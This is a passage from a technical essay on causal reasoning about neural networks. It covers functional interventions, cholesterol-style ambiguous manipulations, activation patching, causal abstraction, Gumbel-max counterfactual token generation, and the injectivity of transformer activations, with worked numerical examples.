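A functional intervention also needs suitable inputs to draw from. Every value c that occurs must sometimes occur together with f(X) = z, a requirement Puli and colleagues call functional positivity. If no indoor picture showed grass, the intervention would have no inputs to draw for the indoor half of the population.

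In the example of the photographed face, age is one of the causes of the photograph, and a functional intervention leaves the population's ages unchanged. Setting h to 13 therefore means finding forty-year-olds and eighty-year-olds who look 65. If h encoded age perfectly, no photograph of a forty-year-old would have h = 13, and the intervention would be undefined. So the more exactly a representation encodes a latent factor, the less scope we have to set the representation in this way.

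### Estimating the effect from data

Wang and Jordan show that a simpler expression gives the same effect without full knowledge of the SCM:

P(Y | do(f(X)=z)) = Σ_c P(Y | f(X)=z, C=c) P(C=c).

It holds under three conditions. C must be exactly computable from X (pinpointability). The pixels that f uses must be able to take all their usual values whatever C is (positivity), and every combination of those values must be possible to observe (observability). Together, these conditions require that C be recoverable from the whole image but not from the pixels that f uses alone.

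Observability fails for whole images because pixels depend on one another too closely. Suppose that pixel j always equals some function g of the others. We can then add α(x_j − g(other pixels)), for any number α, to any formula that predicts Y from the pixels, and the new formula will fit the existing pictures equally well. The formulas differ only on pictures unlike any in the data. Wang and Jordan therefore restrict f to a subset of pixels that doesn't have this problem, which rules out most of what a deep network computes. The problem is smaller when Y is the output of a network that we can run, since we can then compute Y for any picture. But we still have to know how often each picture occurs with each value of C.

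Wang and Jordan then use these effects to bound a counterfactual quantity, the probability that a label would be present with a feature and absent without it. As in the aspirin trial, this probability is at least the difference between the two interventional probabilities. In the invented pictures, that difference is 0 for grass and 1 for a dog. They describe the comparison as adding or removing a feature with all else equal, but under their definition the intervention redraws everything about the picture except C. The result is an average over replacement pictures, which doesn't determine which replacement is the right one for a given picture.

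### One total, several risks

Puli and colleagues consider functional interventions such as setting the cumulative dose of a drug, whereas a traditional intervention would set the dose at each point in time. Ten milligrams taken at once and ten milligrams spread over a week add up to the same total but may affect a patient differently.

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call a manipulation *ambiguous* when the value that we set leaves the values of the underlying causes open. Their example is total cholesterol, with LDL cholesterol causing heart disease and HDL cholesterol preventing it. They invent a population in which each kind is either low or high, independently of the other:

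| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.08 | 0.3 |

A medium total cholesterol carries a risk of 0.1 if HDL is high and LDL is low, and 0.8 if HDL is low and LDL is high. A functional intervention averages these risks, weighted by how common each combination is, which gives (0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8)/0.44 = 0.61. No patient with a medium total has that risk, and a drug that worked through HDL alone would not produce it.

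Spirtes and Scheines consider three ways to report the effect of a medium total: giving the whole range, putting prior probabilities on the underlying levels, or answering "can't tell". They regard a single number as misleading, and point out that a randomised trial would produce one, though nothing in the results would show that they depended on how the trial changed the total. This seems to have happened in real research. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) recount that some diet experiments found that higher total cholesterol lowered the risk of heart disease while others found that it raised it, and they attribute the conflict to treating the total as a cause.

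An ordinary SCM cannot contain a total alongside its parts, because we could then set HDL to 70, LDL to 120 and their total to 180, even though 70 and 120 add up to 190. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) allows definitions such as total = HDL + LDL into the model as constraints. It also introduces an operation that *disconnects* a variable by removing its equation, so that only the constraints and the other variables limit its value.

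Suppose a patient has LDL at 120, HDL at 50 and a third kind, VLDL, at 20, for a total of 190. If we set the total to 210 and leave the other equations in place, the model has no solution. If we disconnect LDL, it rises to 140, and the model predicts more plaque in the arteries. If we disconnect HDL instead, it rises to 70, and the model predicts less plaque. If we disconnect all three, any levels that add up to 210 are a solution. Setting the total therefore has a definite meaning only once we have said which parts will change to match it.

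Beckers and colleagues also consider a point on a plane, which is closer to the case of a latent code. Suppose the point is at (3, 4) and we set its first coordinate to 4. Moving it horizontally to (4, 4) keeps its height. Moving it out along the ray from the origin, to (4, 5.33), keeps its angle. Rotating it about the origin to (4, 3) keeps its distance of 5 from the origin. Each move changes the first coordinate while holding a different second coordinate fixed. A researcher who changes one coordinate of a code and holds the rest fixed has made the same kind of choice, and a different set of coordinates for the same code would give a different edit.

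### When does a coarse variable have a single effect?

A coarse variable can have a definite effect on one outcome but not on another. Its effect on an outcome is definite if every way of producing a given value has the same effect on that outcome. Spirtes and Scheines change their example so that a medium total carries a 0.3 risk of heart disease however it arises. Setting the total then has a definite effect on heart disease. But it still has no definite effect on a second disease, whose probability is 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when HDL is high.

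A complete hidden layer is an unambiguous cause of a network's output if all of the input's influence on the output passes through that layer, because two photographs with the same activations h must then give the same output. The layer may still be an ambiguous cause of other things, such as how old human viewers think the person is. A single direction within the layer may be ambiguous even for the output, because the rest of the layer can vary.

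Chalupka and colleagues use the requirement of a single effect to construct variables from pixels. They place two images in the same *causal class* for a behaviour T if P(T | man(I=i)) is the same for both. The *visual cause* of T is the variable that records an image's class. All images in a class therefore have the same effect on T.

In their main example, two hidden switches, H1 and H2, are each on half the time. H1 puts a vertical bar in a picture and H2 a horizontal one. T is more likely when the picture contains a horizontal bar, and also when H1 is on. The vertical bar does nothing, but it predicts T because H1 influences both. To add some numbers, let the probability of T be 0.1, plus 0.3 if H1 is on, plus 0.4 if there is a horizontal bar:

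| Bars in the picture | P(T) when the picture arises naturally | P(T) when an experimenter shows the picture |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| vertical only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| horizontal only | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| both | 0.8 | 0.65 |

When the experimenter chooses the picture, H1 is on half the time whatever the picture contains, so only the horizontal bar matters.

The four natural probabilities divide the pictures into four groups, and the causal classes merge these groups without splitting any. According to the causal coarsening theorem of Chalupka and colleagues, this is true of all models of this kind except a set of measure zero. An experimenter can therefore sort the pictures by what they predict and test one from each group, so four experiments are enough here, however many pictures there are. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) extends the approach to group the values of the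 effect as well as those of the cause.

Chalupka and colleagues define setting the visual cause to a new value as replacing the image with one that has the new value but keeps the remaining predictive information, such as the vertical bar. Sometimes no such image exists, because the cause and the other information may involve the same pixels. Their algorithm looks for the nearest image with the new value and does not check that the other information stays the same. In an experiment on pictures of bars, at first almost 40% of its edits failed to change the cause. After twenty rounds of testing and retraining, about 6% failed.

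Putting causes in the same class only if their effects are exactly equal is a strict requirement. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, imagine that 2.6% of people would die before fifty if they smoked Marlboro and 2.4% if they smoked another brand. The requirement puts the two brands in different classes, although "smoker" would be precise enough for most purposes. They propose grouping causes by an agent's interests, with the options that maximise expected utility in one class and all other options in another. This merges the brands, but it would also merge a slightly inferior option with a disastrous one. Requiring exact equality is even less practical for a network that outputs a continuous score, since hardly any two images will receive exactly the same score. Any practical grouping will need to tolerate some difference in effects, and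 how much depends on what the researcher wants to know.

Rubenstein and colleagues state the requirement for whole models. Let τ be the function that computes the coarse variables from the detailed ones, as addition computes a total from LDL and HDL. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) describes two ways to predict the result of a coarse intervention. We can make a matching intervention in the detailed model and apply τ to the result, or we can work in the coarse model throughout. If both ways always give the same distribution, and interventions combine in the same way in the two models, the coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one.

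This is hard to satisfy even for simple averages. Suppose that two neurons in one brain region influence two neurons in another, and that a researcher records only each region's average activity. Raising the first region's average by 1 means adding two units of activity, split between its neurons. If each unit adds 3 to the second region's total regardless of which neuron receives it, the second region's average always rises by 3. If a unit added to the second neuron raises that total by only 1, the average can rise by anything from 1 to 3, depending on the split. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, in linear models of this form, averages give an exact transformation when every detailed cause has the same total effect. Their results hold for a stated list of interventions and could fail for a longer one. The researchers leave counterfactuals to later work.

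### Averaging over what a representation leaves out

Learned representations will often fail these tests. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the requirement the abstract invariance condition. Two detailed values may share a coarse value only if they have the same downstream effects. A representation with fewer numbers than the image discards information, and it violates the condition if any of that information has downstream effects. Researchers can rarely check this because they do not know the true model.

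Xia and Bareinboim's solution is to treat the missing detail as noise. In their example, two insurance companies sell three plans, two of them cheap. A claim succeeds with probability 0.9 on one cheap plan and 0.1 on the other. The first company sells the good cheap plan four times as often as the bad one, and the second company does the reverse. Giving a customer "a cheap plan" then means drawing one of the two in the proportions usual at that customer's company. The claim succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second. Since their model splits customers equally between the companies, the overall effect of a cheap plan is 0.50. (They report 0.596, from a sum that weights the companies 0.7 and 0.3.)

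In the detailed model, the company affects a claim only through the plan. In the coarse model, the company still matters after we set the plan to "cheap", because it affects which cheap plan the customer gets. The coarse causal graph therefore needs an extra arrow from company to claim, and a researcher who kept the original graph could draw false conclusions. Xia and Bareinboim prove that, with suitable additions of this kind, a coarse model can agree with the detailed one on every query about the coarse variables, including counterfactuals, provided we interpret each coarse intervention as a draw of this sort.

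The draw follows the same rule as a functional intervention, which fixes the causes and then chooses among the values that fit, in their usual proportions. Xia and Bareinboim acknowledge that other rules are possible, and the choice of rule matters whenever an intervention would change those proportions. For example, if a regulator withdrew the good cheap plan, customers with a cheap plan would succeed with probability 0.1 at both companies.

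Population proportions are also the wrong weights for a question about one person, because answering it requires abduction. The forty-year-old who went grey early would probably be greyer than most people at 65, but a draw from the population would tend to give a more common combination of grey hair and wrinkles.

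## Does overwriting an activation answer an interventional or a counterfactual question about the network?

Overwriting an activation answers a counterfactual question if we look at a single run whose input and randomness we know, though not everyone accepts this. If we average the results over many prompts, it answers an interventional question.

In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on one input, stores some of its activations, and inserts them into a run on another input. Steering adds a direction to an activation, and ablation replaces an activation with zero or with its average. Joshi and colleagues place all three at the second level of Pearl's hierarchy. In their example, a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have written if its layer 5 activations had taken the values they take for "The Colosseum is in".

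To answer this by Pearl's three steps, we would first have to infer what, beyond the recorded activations, led the model from this prompt to "Paris" (abduction). Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs only the action step, inserting the Colosseum values, because it lacks the structural model that abduction and prediction need. They conclude that most "counterfactual" claims about the insides of networks are really interventional.

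They also describe the three levels for a model that refuses harmful requests. At the first level, a classifier can predict from the activations whether the model will refuse. At the second, overwriting the activations changes how often it refuses the tested prompts. At the third, we take one prompt that got past the safeguards and ask which change to the activations would have made the model refuse it.

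Joshi and colleagues do not always classify methods the same way. In one list, they put patching for a particular prompt at the third level. In their closing checklist, they also put interchange interventions (a form of patching described below) at the third level, although elsewhere they place these at the second. They leave open when activation patching in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, coincides with a counterfactual.

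### A patched run is a potential response

For a network without randomness, we can derive the answer. The weights fix the equations a(l) = f(l)(a(l−1)), and the only exogenous variable is the prompt x. Suppose the network has processed the prompt x₀ and produced the output y₀. We want to know what the output would have been if a(5) had been a′.

1. Abduction: we know the prompt, so the updated distribution gives x₀ probability 1. There are no other exogenous variables to infer.
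2. Action: we replace the equation for a(5) by the constant a′.
3. Prediction: we run the remaining layers.

The result is the potential response Y_{a(5)=a′}(x₀), and patching performs exactly this calculation. With y₀, we then know both what happened in this run and what would have happened in the same run under an intervention, so the result is a counterfactual in the strict sense. Joshi and colleagues ask what else about the model's internal state led to "Paris", but if the same prompt always gives the same output, there is nothing else. The structural model they find missing is the network's own program. The causal hierarchy theorem is no obstacle when we know the mechanism and can rerun it on the same noise, as we can here.

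The Eiffel Tower example also shows that a counterfactual can be correct but uninformative. If a(5) is the complete output of layer 5, the later layers receive nothing else, so the patched run must produce the same output as the Colosseum run. We could have predicted that without patching. Patching is more informative when it replaces only part of a layer, such as the activations at one word.

A hypothetical refusal filter illustrates the difference between single runs and averages. Of its two hidden units, h₁ is 1 if the prompt contains alarming words, and h₂ is 1 if the prompt asks for something harmful. The filter refuses when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 0.4. The four combinations of h₁ and h₂ are equally common across prompts.

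| h₁, h₂ | Unmodified filter | h₁ set to 0 | h₁ set to its average, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | complies | complies | refuses |
| 0, 1 | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| 1, 0 | refuses | complies | refuses |
| 1, 1 | refuses | refuses | refuses |

Every entry in the last two columns is a potential response for one kind of prompt. The unmodified filter refuses 75% of prompts. It refuses 50% with h₁ set to 0 and 100% with h₁ set to 0.5, and these two rates are second-level quantities.

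From the refusal rates alone, we can infer only that the filter would have accepted between one third and two thirds of the prompts it refused, had h₁ been 0. The individual rows show that the share is exactly one third, because only one of the three refused kinds of prompt changes to accepted. A paper that reports only the average effect of a patch omits this information, even if the researchers had the result for each prompt. An average effect of zero is even compatible with a patch that reverses the output on every prompt, as in model B of the coin example.

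### Necessity, uniqueness and meaning

Knowing what a network would have done under one edit does not establish that the edited part is necessary for the behaviour. For a prompt with alarming words and a harmless request, h₁ looks necessary for refusal if we set it to 0, and unnecessary if we set it to its average. Both results are correct because they answer questions with different antecedents. Joshi and colleagues define necessity for a given input as a change in the output when the component is set to zero, and say that a structural model must specify what stays fixed. The network's equations specify what stays fixed, but not whether zero is the right replacement.

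When both units are active, neither is necessary, because either one alone is enough to cause a refusal. A researcher who ablated them one at a time on such prompts would find no effect and might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

A separate problem is that different interventions can produce the same behavior. Setting h₁ to 1 makes the filter refuse everything, but so does setting h₂ to 1. Someone who tested only h₁ might call it "the refusal mechanism". Joshi and colleagues warn against the same inference in real networks, where a successful patch shows that one pathway is sufficient but doesn't rule out others. They endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's proposal to patch in both directions, putting activations from a working run into a failing one to test sufficiency and doing the reverse to test necessity. This would expose some mistakes, but it would still miss a backup pathway that the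 experimenter didn't think to disable.

A patch also doesn't establish what the edited vector means. The labels of h₁ and h₂ are correct because we invented the filter. In a real network, researchers often find a direction by comparing two sets of texts, such as honest and dishonest ones. Joshi and colleagues point out that if the honest texts are also more formal, the direction may fit "formality" just as well as "honesty". Under either label, the patch accurately shows how the network responds to a change in that vector, even if no ordinary prompt would produce the edited activation.

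### How papers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how often papers claim more than their methods support. They took 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of neural networks and compared the level of each claim's wording with the level of the method behind it. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% were worded at a higher level than the method. The gap was one level for 41.1% of the claims, typically a patching experiment described with phrases such as "the circuit", and two levels for 12.4%.

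Claude Opus 4.5 made the original classifications under human oversight. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims independently. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. It was 0.66 for the level of the method, 0.56 for the level of the claim, and 0.11 for the annotators' confidence. They had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance, so agreement on the level of the claim fell short.

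The share of claims with a gap varied widely by annotator, from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. In the standardised repeat, Opus 4.5 found gaps in 41.9% of claims, well below its original figure. People checked 43 of the claims against the papers, and 84% needed no correction.

The result depends as much on the scoring rules as on the annotators. The study counts "encodes" as third-level language, but the checklist in the same paper treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. The study also counts "the circuit" as third-level because the phrase implies uniqueness, although Joshi and colleagues say elsewhere that the gap between finding a circuit and finding the only one is not a mismatch of levels. If such conventional wording is treated as harmless in the 12 claims where it was the only source of a gap, the total falls to 47.0%.

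They ask readers not to take the result as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable. It supports the weaker conclusion that many papers use wording that readers could take to claim more than the experiments show.

### Interchange interventions

Some researchers patch activations to test hypotheses about which algorithm a network has learned. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes a common theory for this work. It compares a network to the weather or an economy, systems of many interacting small variables that we understand through a few large ones. The theory treats the network as a detailed causal model and the proposed algorithm as a coarse one, and requires interventions on the two to match, much as Rubenstein and colleagues did for exact transformations.

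A network takes two pairs of shapes as input and has to classify whether both pairs match or both fail to match. A natural algorithm computes P, whether the first pair matches, then Q, whether the second does, and answers "yes" if P and Q are equal. If the base input is two circles followed by a circle and a square, P is true and Q is false, so the answer is "no". In another input, the source, the first pair is a star and a circle, so P is false. If we replace the base's value of P with the source's and keep the base's value of Q, both are false and the algorithm answers "yes".

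An *interchange intervention* makes the corresponding change in the network. The researcher takes the part of the state that supposedly holds P, copies its value from the source run into the base run, and checks whether the network now answers "yes" too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree.

Papers often call the algorithm's answer, "yes", the counterfactual output. The antecedent "had the first pair not matched" is about the hypothesised variable P, and the base input still contains two circles. The experiment compares the algorithm's potential response with the network's. Joshi and colleagues put interchange interventions at the second level, arguing that they test a regularity across pairs of inputs. That description fits the accuracy score, which is an average, but each comparison in that average is between two potential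 responses.

A variable such as P need not have its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search looks for a linear change of coordinates in which some of the new coordinates hold the variable. In a layer with two neurons, for example, the new coordinates might be their sum and difference. A base activation of (3, 1) then becomes (4, 2), and a source activation of (5, 5) becomes (10, 0). Replacing the base's sum with the source's while keeping the base's difference gives (10, 2), which corresponds to neuron values of (6, 4). The rest of the network then runs on these values, although neither neuron had its new value in either original run.

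### Can any network match any algorithm?

The theory allows the change of coordinates to be non-linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without a restriction such as linearity, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. They assume, among other things, that different inputs always produce different hidden activations and that, for every output, some activation makes the later layers produce it.

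Informally, suppose a very flexible map is applied to the shape-comparison network. Because every input produces distinct activations, the map can identify which shapes were present, compare them, and store the result in a coordinate labelled P. After the swap, it can translate the new coordinates into an activation that makes the later layers give the algorithm's answer. Since the map has done the comparison, the perfect score doesn't show whether the network ever compared the shapes itself.

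Sutter and colleagues also tested this in practice. On the shape-comparison task, non-linear maps reached over 80% accuracy with untrained, randomly initialised networks. A second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, and a task in which the model must identify the indirect object of a sentence, for example by completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised Pythia models. They also aligned the task's algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task.

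The simplest way to avoid the problem is to allow only linear maps, but this assumes networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they don't always. If a linear search fails, the network might not use the algorithm, or it might use the algorithm but store P in a curved arrangement.

A second reply is to penalize complex maps. As the Pythia models trained, the complexity needed for a perfect match fell, which suggests that the network does learn something like the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity.

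Work on probes, the classifiers that researchers train on activations, suggests a third. As Joshi and colleagues recount, Hewitt and Liang trained probes on both real and random labels to find out how much of a probe's success came from the probe itself. Researchers could likewise fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and report only the trained network's improvement over it. If both scored 100%, the reported improvement would be zero. This would remove false successes, but it wouldn't help researchers choose between two algorithms that both beat the baseline.

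The theorem does not affect the derivation for patched runs. No matter how strange the map is, the patched run still shows what the network would have done with that activation. But it may not be correct to describe the edit as "had P been false".

### When the network samples its output

The discussion so far has assumed that the prompt determines the output, but language models usually add randomness. At each step, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) and converts the scores to probabilities. Separate software, called the sampler, then draws the next token. The unit is now the prompt together with the sampler's noise, so a patched run with fresh noise belongs to a different unit.

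*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that gives blue as its favourite colour and adds that it is the colour of the sea. If we change "blue" to "purple" and let the model continue with fresh noise, it might generate thanks for the question instead. It might do that even if we left "blue" alone, so we learn little about the effect of the edit from the difference. With the original noise, the model continues by describing purple as the colour of lavender.

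To reuse noise, we need an equation that turns probabilities and noise into a token. Chatzi and colleagues use one called Gumbel-max, as do Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, who worked independently. Each token t receives its own noise value U_t, and the sampler picks the token with the largest total:

next token = argmax_t (ℓ_t + U_t),

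where ℓ_t is the token's logit. The noise values are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, for which P(U ≤ u) = exp(−exp(−u)). With this noise, each token wins with exactly the probability that the network gave it.

Suppose "Paris" has probability 0.6 and "Rome" 0.4. We can use the logarithms of these, −0.51 and −0.92, as the logits. Adding noise of 0.2 for Paris and 0.3 for Rome gives totals of −0.31 and −0.62, so the model outputs "Paris". An edit to the network then changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7. With the same noise, the totals become −1.00 and −0.06, so this run would have produced "Rome".

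Chatzi and colleagues record the state of the random number generator at every step so that they can recreate the noise exactly. Saving only the initial seed is not enough, because the edited input may have a different number of tokens. Recording every state makes all the noise known, so every edit has a single answer.

In one demonstration, a model wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who reaches a golden island and ends up alone. Researchers then changed her name to Maeve and had the model generate the story again. With fresh sampling noise, the new story departed from the original after a few tokens. With the original noise, it stayed the same for longer, but then Maeve wished for her lost love to return, and he did. Because the noise was the same in this second case, the change in plot came from the change of name.

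They also replaced tokens in answers to 2,000 questions, twice per answer, and had two models rewrite the text that followed. The new text was closer to the original when the models reused the original noise.

Comparing individual outputs with their counterfactual versions can reveal effects that summary statistics hide. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct generate fictional census records, then changed the sex in each record and regenerated everything after it with the same noise. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when their sex was changed to female, and most women's stayed the same or rose when theirs was changed to male, even though men and women had the same median income in the original records. These are counterfactuals about the model's runs, since the people in the records do not exist.

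### Inferring the noise behind an existing sentence

Ravfogel and colleagues start from a sentence whose noise nobody recorded, so they need abduction. Their method, hindsight Gumbel sampling, draws noise values that could have produced the observed sentence. At each position in the sentence it does the following:

1. Draw a total for the token that did appear, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ_t exp(ℓ_t).
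2. Draw a total for every other token, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit and cut off at the first total, so that the observed token still wins.
3. Subtract each token's logit from its total, which leaves the noise.

The edited model then generates text using this noise, with fresh noise for any text beyond the length of the original sentence. Many noise values fit the same sentence, so repeating the procedure can give different results, each of which is a draw from the counterfactual distribution.

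Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects of common edits to GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b. They used MEMIT, which alters a model's weights to change a particular fact, to make one copy of GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris and another place koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. They also steered models towards honesty or a different gender, and compared LLaMA3-8b with a version trained to follow instructions.

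For each pair of models, the original model continued 500 prompts, each the first five words of a random Wikipedia sentence, by up to 25 tokens. Hardly any of these sentences would concern the Louvre or koalas, so a perfectly targeted edit should leave them unchanged. Ravfogel and colleagues measured the change by normalised edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions between two texts relative to their length. The MEMIT edits, the most precise they tested, changed the text by 10 to 15%. Other interventions changed it more, and under instruction tuning, for example, an Egyptian weightlifter became a squash player. Small changes accumulate because each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

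The second experiment used 75 generated sentences that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the counterfactual versions placed the museum in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. Other details often changed too. In one sentence, the museum's location changed from Paris to Rome, its founder from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and its founding date from 1308 to 1108.

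The 45.4% is probably higher than the rate at which the edited model would write "Paris" in fresh text. Every original sentence contained "Paris", so the inferred noise is biased towards that word. Suppose the original model gives Paris a probability of 90% and Rome 10%, and the edited model gives each 50%. With Gumbel noise, "Paris" would then remain in 0.5/0.9, or 56%, of the sentences that originally had it. The counterfactual rate correctly describes what would have happened to these sentences, but it's a poor measure of how well the edit works in general.

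### Token probabilities don't determine the noise model

Ravfogel et al. and Chatzi et al. acknowledge that Gumbel-max is one of many samplers that reproduce the same token probabilities. Another common method, inverse CDF sampling, lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a number uniformly from that range, and picks the token whose segment contains the number.

Suppose a model gives Paris, Rome and London probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and an edit changes them to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The original run produced "London". How likely is it that the edited model would have produced "London" too?

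| Sampler | Probability of "London" after the edit |
|---|---|
| Inverse CDF, in the order Paris, Rome, London | 1 |
| Inverse CDF, in the order Paris, London, Rome | 0 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.8 |
| Separate noise for each set of probabilities | 0.25 |

In the first row, London occupies the stretch from 0.75 to 1 both before and after the edit, so nothing changes. In the second, London occupies the stretch from 0.5 to 0.75 before the edit, and Rome occupies all of it afterwards. The two rows differ only in the order in which the software lists the tokens. We could not determine which row is right from any amount of text from either model, for the same reason that no experiment could separate models A and B.

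Both groups prefer Gumbel-max partly because it has counterfactual stability. This means that an edit can change the observed token to another only if it multiplies the other token's probability by a larger factor than the observed token's. In the example, this rules out a switch from London to Paris, whose probability fell, but allows a switch to Rome, so it excludes only the last row of the table.

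Ravfogel and colleagues also draw on the theory of choice to argue for Gumbel-max. The psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled choice by giving each option a fixed score plus random noise and selecting the option with the highest total. If the noise values are independent and share one distribution, and there are more than two options, only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities, which makes Gumbel-max the only suitable sampler of this form. Ravfogel and colleagues justify using Thurstone's form mainly by precedent, and they note that other samplers are also counterfactually stable. Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal's argument that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application, and that stability can allow some of the counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

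Text that a computer has already generated came from a particular sampler, which anyone with access to the software can identify. If it was an inverse CDF sampler, what that run would have produced under the intervention depends on the order of the vocabulary, even if that order seems arbitrary. A Gumbel-max calculation would give the counterfactual output of a different machine with the same token probabilities. That may well be the more useful comparison, but a researcher who makes it has chosen the noise model for its usefulness and should say so.

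### Noise at the level of meaning

A stable sampler favours the token that appeared, even if that token means something else after the edit. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text-based game in which a model meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual question is what the model would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Reusing the token-level noise makes "2" more likely, so the model's cautious choice in the first scene raises the predicted chance of a reckless one in the second. If the new scene has more options than the old one, the extra options have no noise values.

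Pona and colleagues add a variable Y for the meaning of an action, such as whether it is courageous, and attach the noise to Y. They infer the noise that produced the observed value of Y, use it to compute how likely each value of Y is in the new scene, and then choose an action that fits, weighting each by how likely the model is to take it. The categories for Y can come from an expert or from another language model. The method needs only samples of the model's output, not access to its internals.

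Averaging the results over the original distribution of the noise provably gives back the model's ordinary behaviour in the new scene. Any sound method must have this property, but every sampler in the table above also has it, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

Pona and colleagues steered GPT2-XL from male towards female biographies and checked whether the most probable profession changed. It changed in 4% of cases with their method and in 40% with token-level noise. In a test on Reddit comments, they replaced a word in the prompt and checked whether the emotion of the continuation changed. For the same model, it changed in 2% and 32% of cases, respectively.

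These results show that the method preserves the feature it was designed to preserve, but not that its answers are more accurate, because it deliberately overrides the process that chose the tokens. Overriding that process seems reasonable for the game, since we want to know how a cautious player would act and the numbering of the options is arbitrary. The biographies are a harder case because Ravfogel and colleagues would count a change of profession as a side effect of the steering, and their experiment was designed to find such effects. A method that carries the profession over from the original text will hide most of them.

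## Does an edited activation correspond to any possible input?

Usually no input produces exactly the activation that an edit creates. In that case, the edited run shows what the network would output with that activation, but not what it would have computed from a different input.

In the refusal filter from the previous section, a prompt with alarming words and a harmless request sets the hidden units (h₁, h₂) to (1, 0). Setting h₁ to 0 gives (0, 0), the same state that any calmly worded, harmless prompt produces, so the edited run also shows how the filter treats those prompts. If we instead set h₁ to its average, the state becomes (0.5, 0). The filter refuses, but no prompt produces that state, so this refusal doesn't show how the filter responds to any prompt.

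### Tracing an activation back to its input

A map from inputs to activations is *injective* if different inputs always give different activations, and *surjective* if every activation comes from some input. An injective map need not be surjective. For example, doubling whole numbers is injective, since different numbers have different doubles, but it isn't surjective onto the whole numbers, since no whole number doubles to 7.

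*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost never produce the same last-token activation in a transformer, even though transformers contain steps that discard information, such as rescaling activations to a standard size. Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. They construct weights that separate the two prompts, which shows that the function is not zero everywhere, so random initial weights separate the prompts with probability 1. They also show that a finite number of steps of gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot move the weights into the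 set where the distance is zero.

The proof assumes smooth activation functions and unrounded numbers. Somebody could still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same input vector. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts in each of several trained models and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits produced no collisions either. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports that rounding the activations themselves produced no collisions at 8 bits and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

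We can trace a natural activation, meaning one that a network computes without any edit, back to its prompt. SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, does this but needs the activations at every position of one layer. It tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

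Injectivity implies that activation patching can create a combination of activations that no prompt produces. Suppose we run "The Eiffel Tower is in" and replace only the activation at the last word with the one from "The Colosseum is in". The new activation can only have come from the Colosseum prompt, while those at the earlier words can only have come from the Eiffel Tower prompt. Replacing the whole layer would avoid this problem, but the patched run would then just repeat the Colosseum run.

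### Which activations can a prompt reach?

There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so they can produce only finitely many activations. Activation space is continuous, so almost every point in it corresponds to no such prompt.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering produces, with probability 1, an activation that no prompt can produce. This holds for a random steering vector and for the usual kind, the difference between a network's average activations on two sets of prompts. A specially chosen vector can make the activation at one token match that of another prompt, but the activations at the next token will then differ from that prompt's.

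They also ran SipIt on three small language models. It recovered the prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. When they instead chose the nearest token at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, and the unsteered model gave its ordinary response to that prompt.

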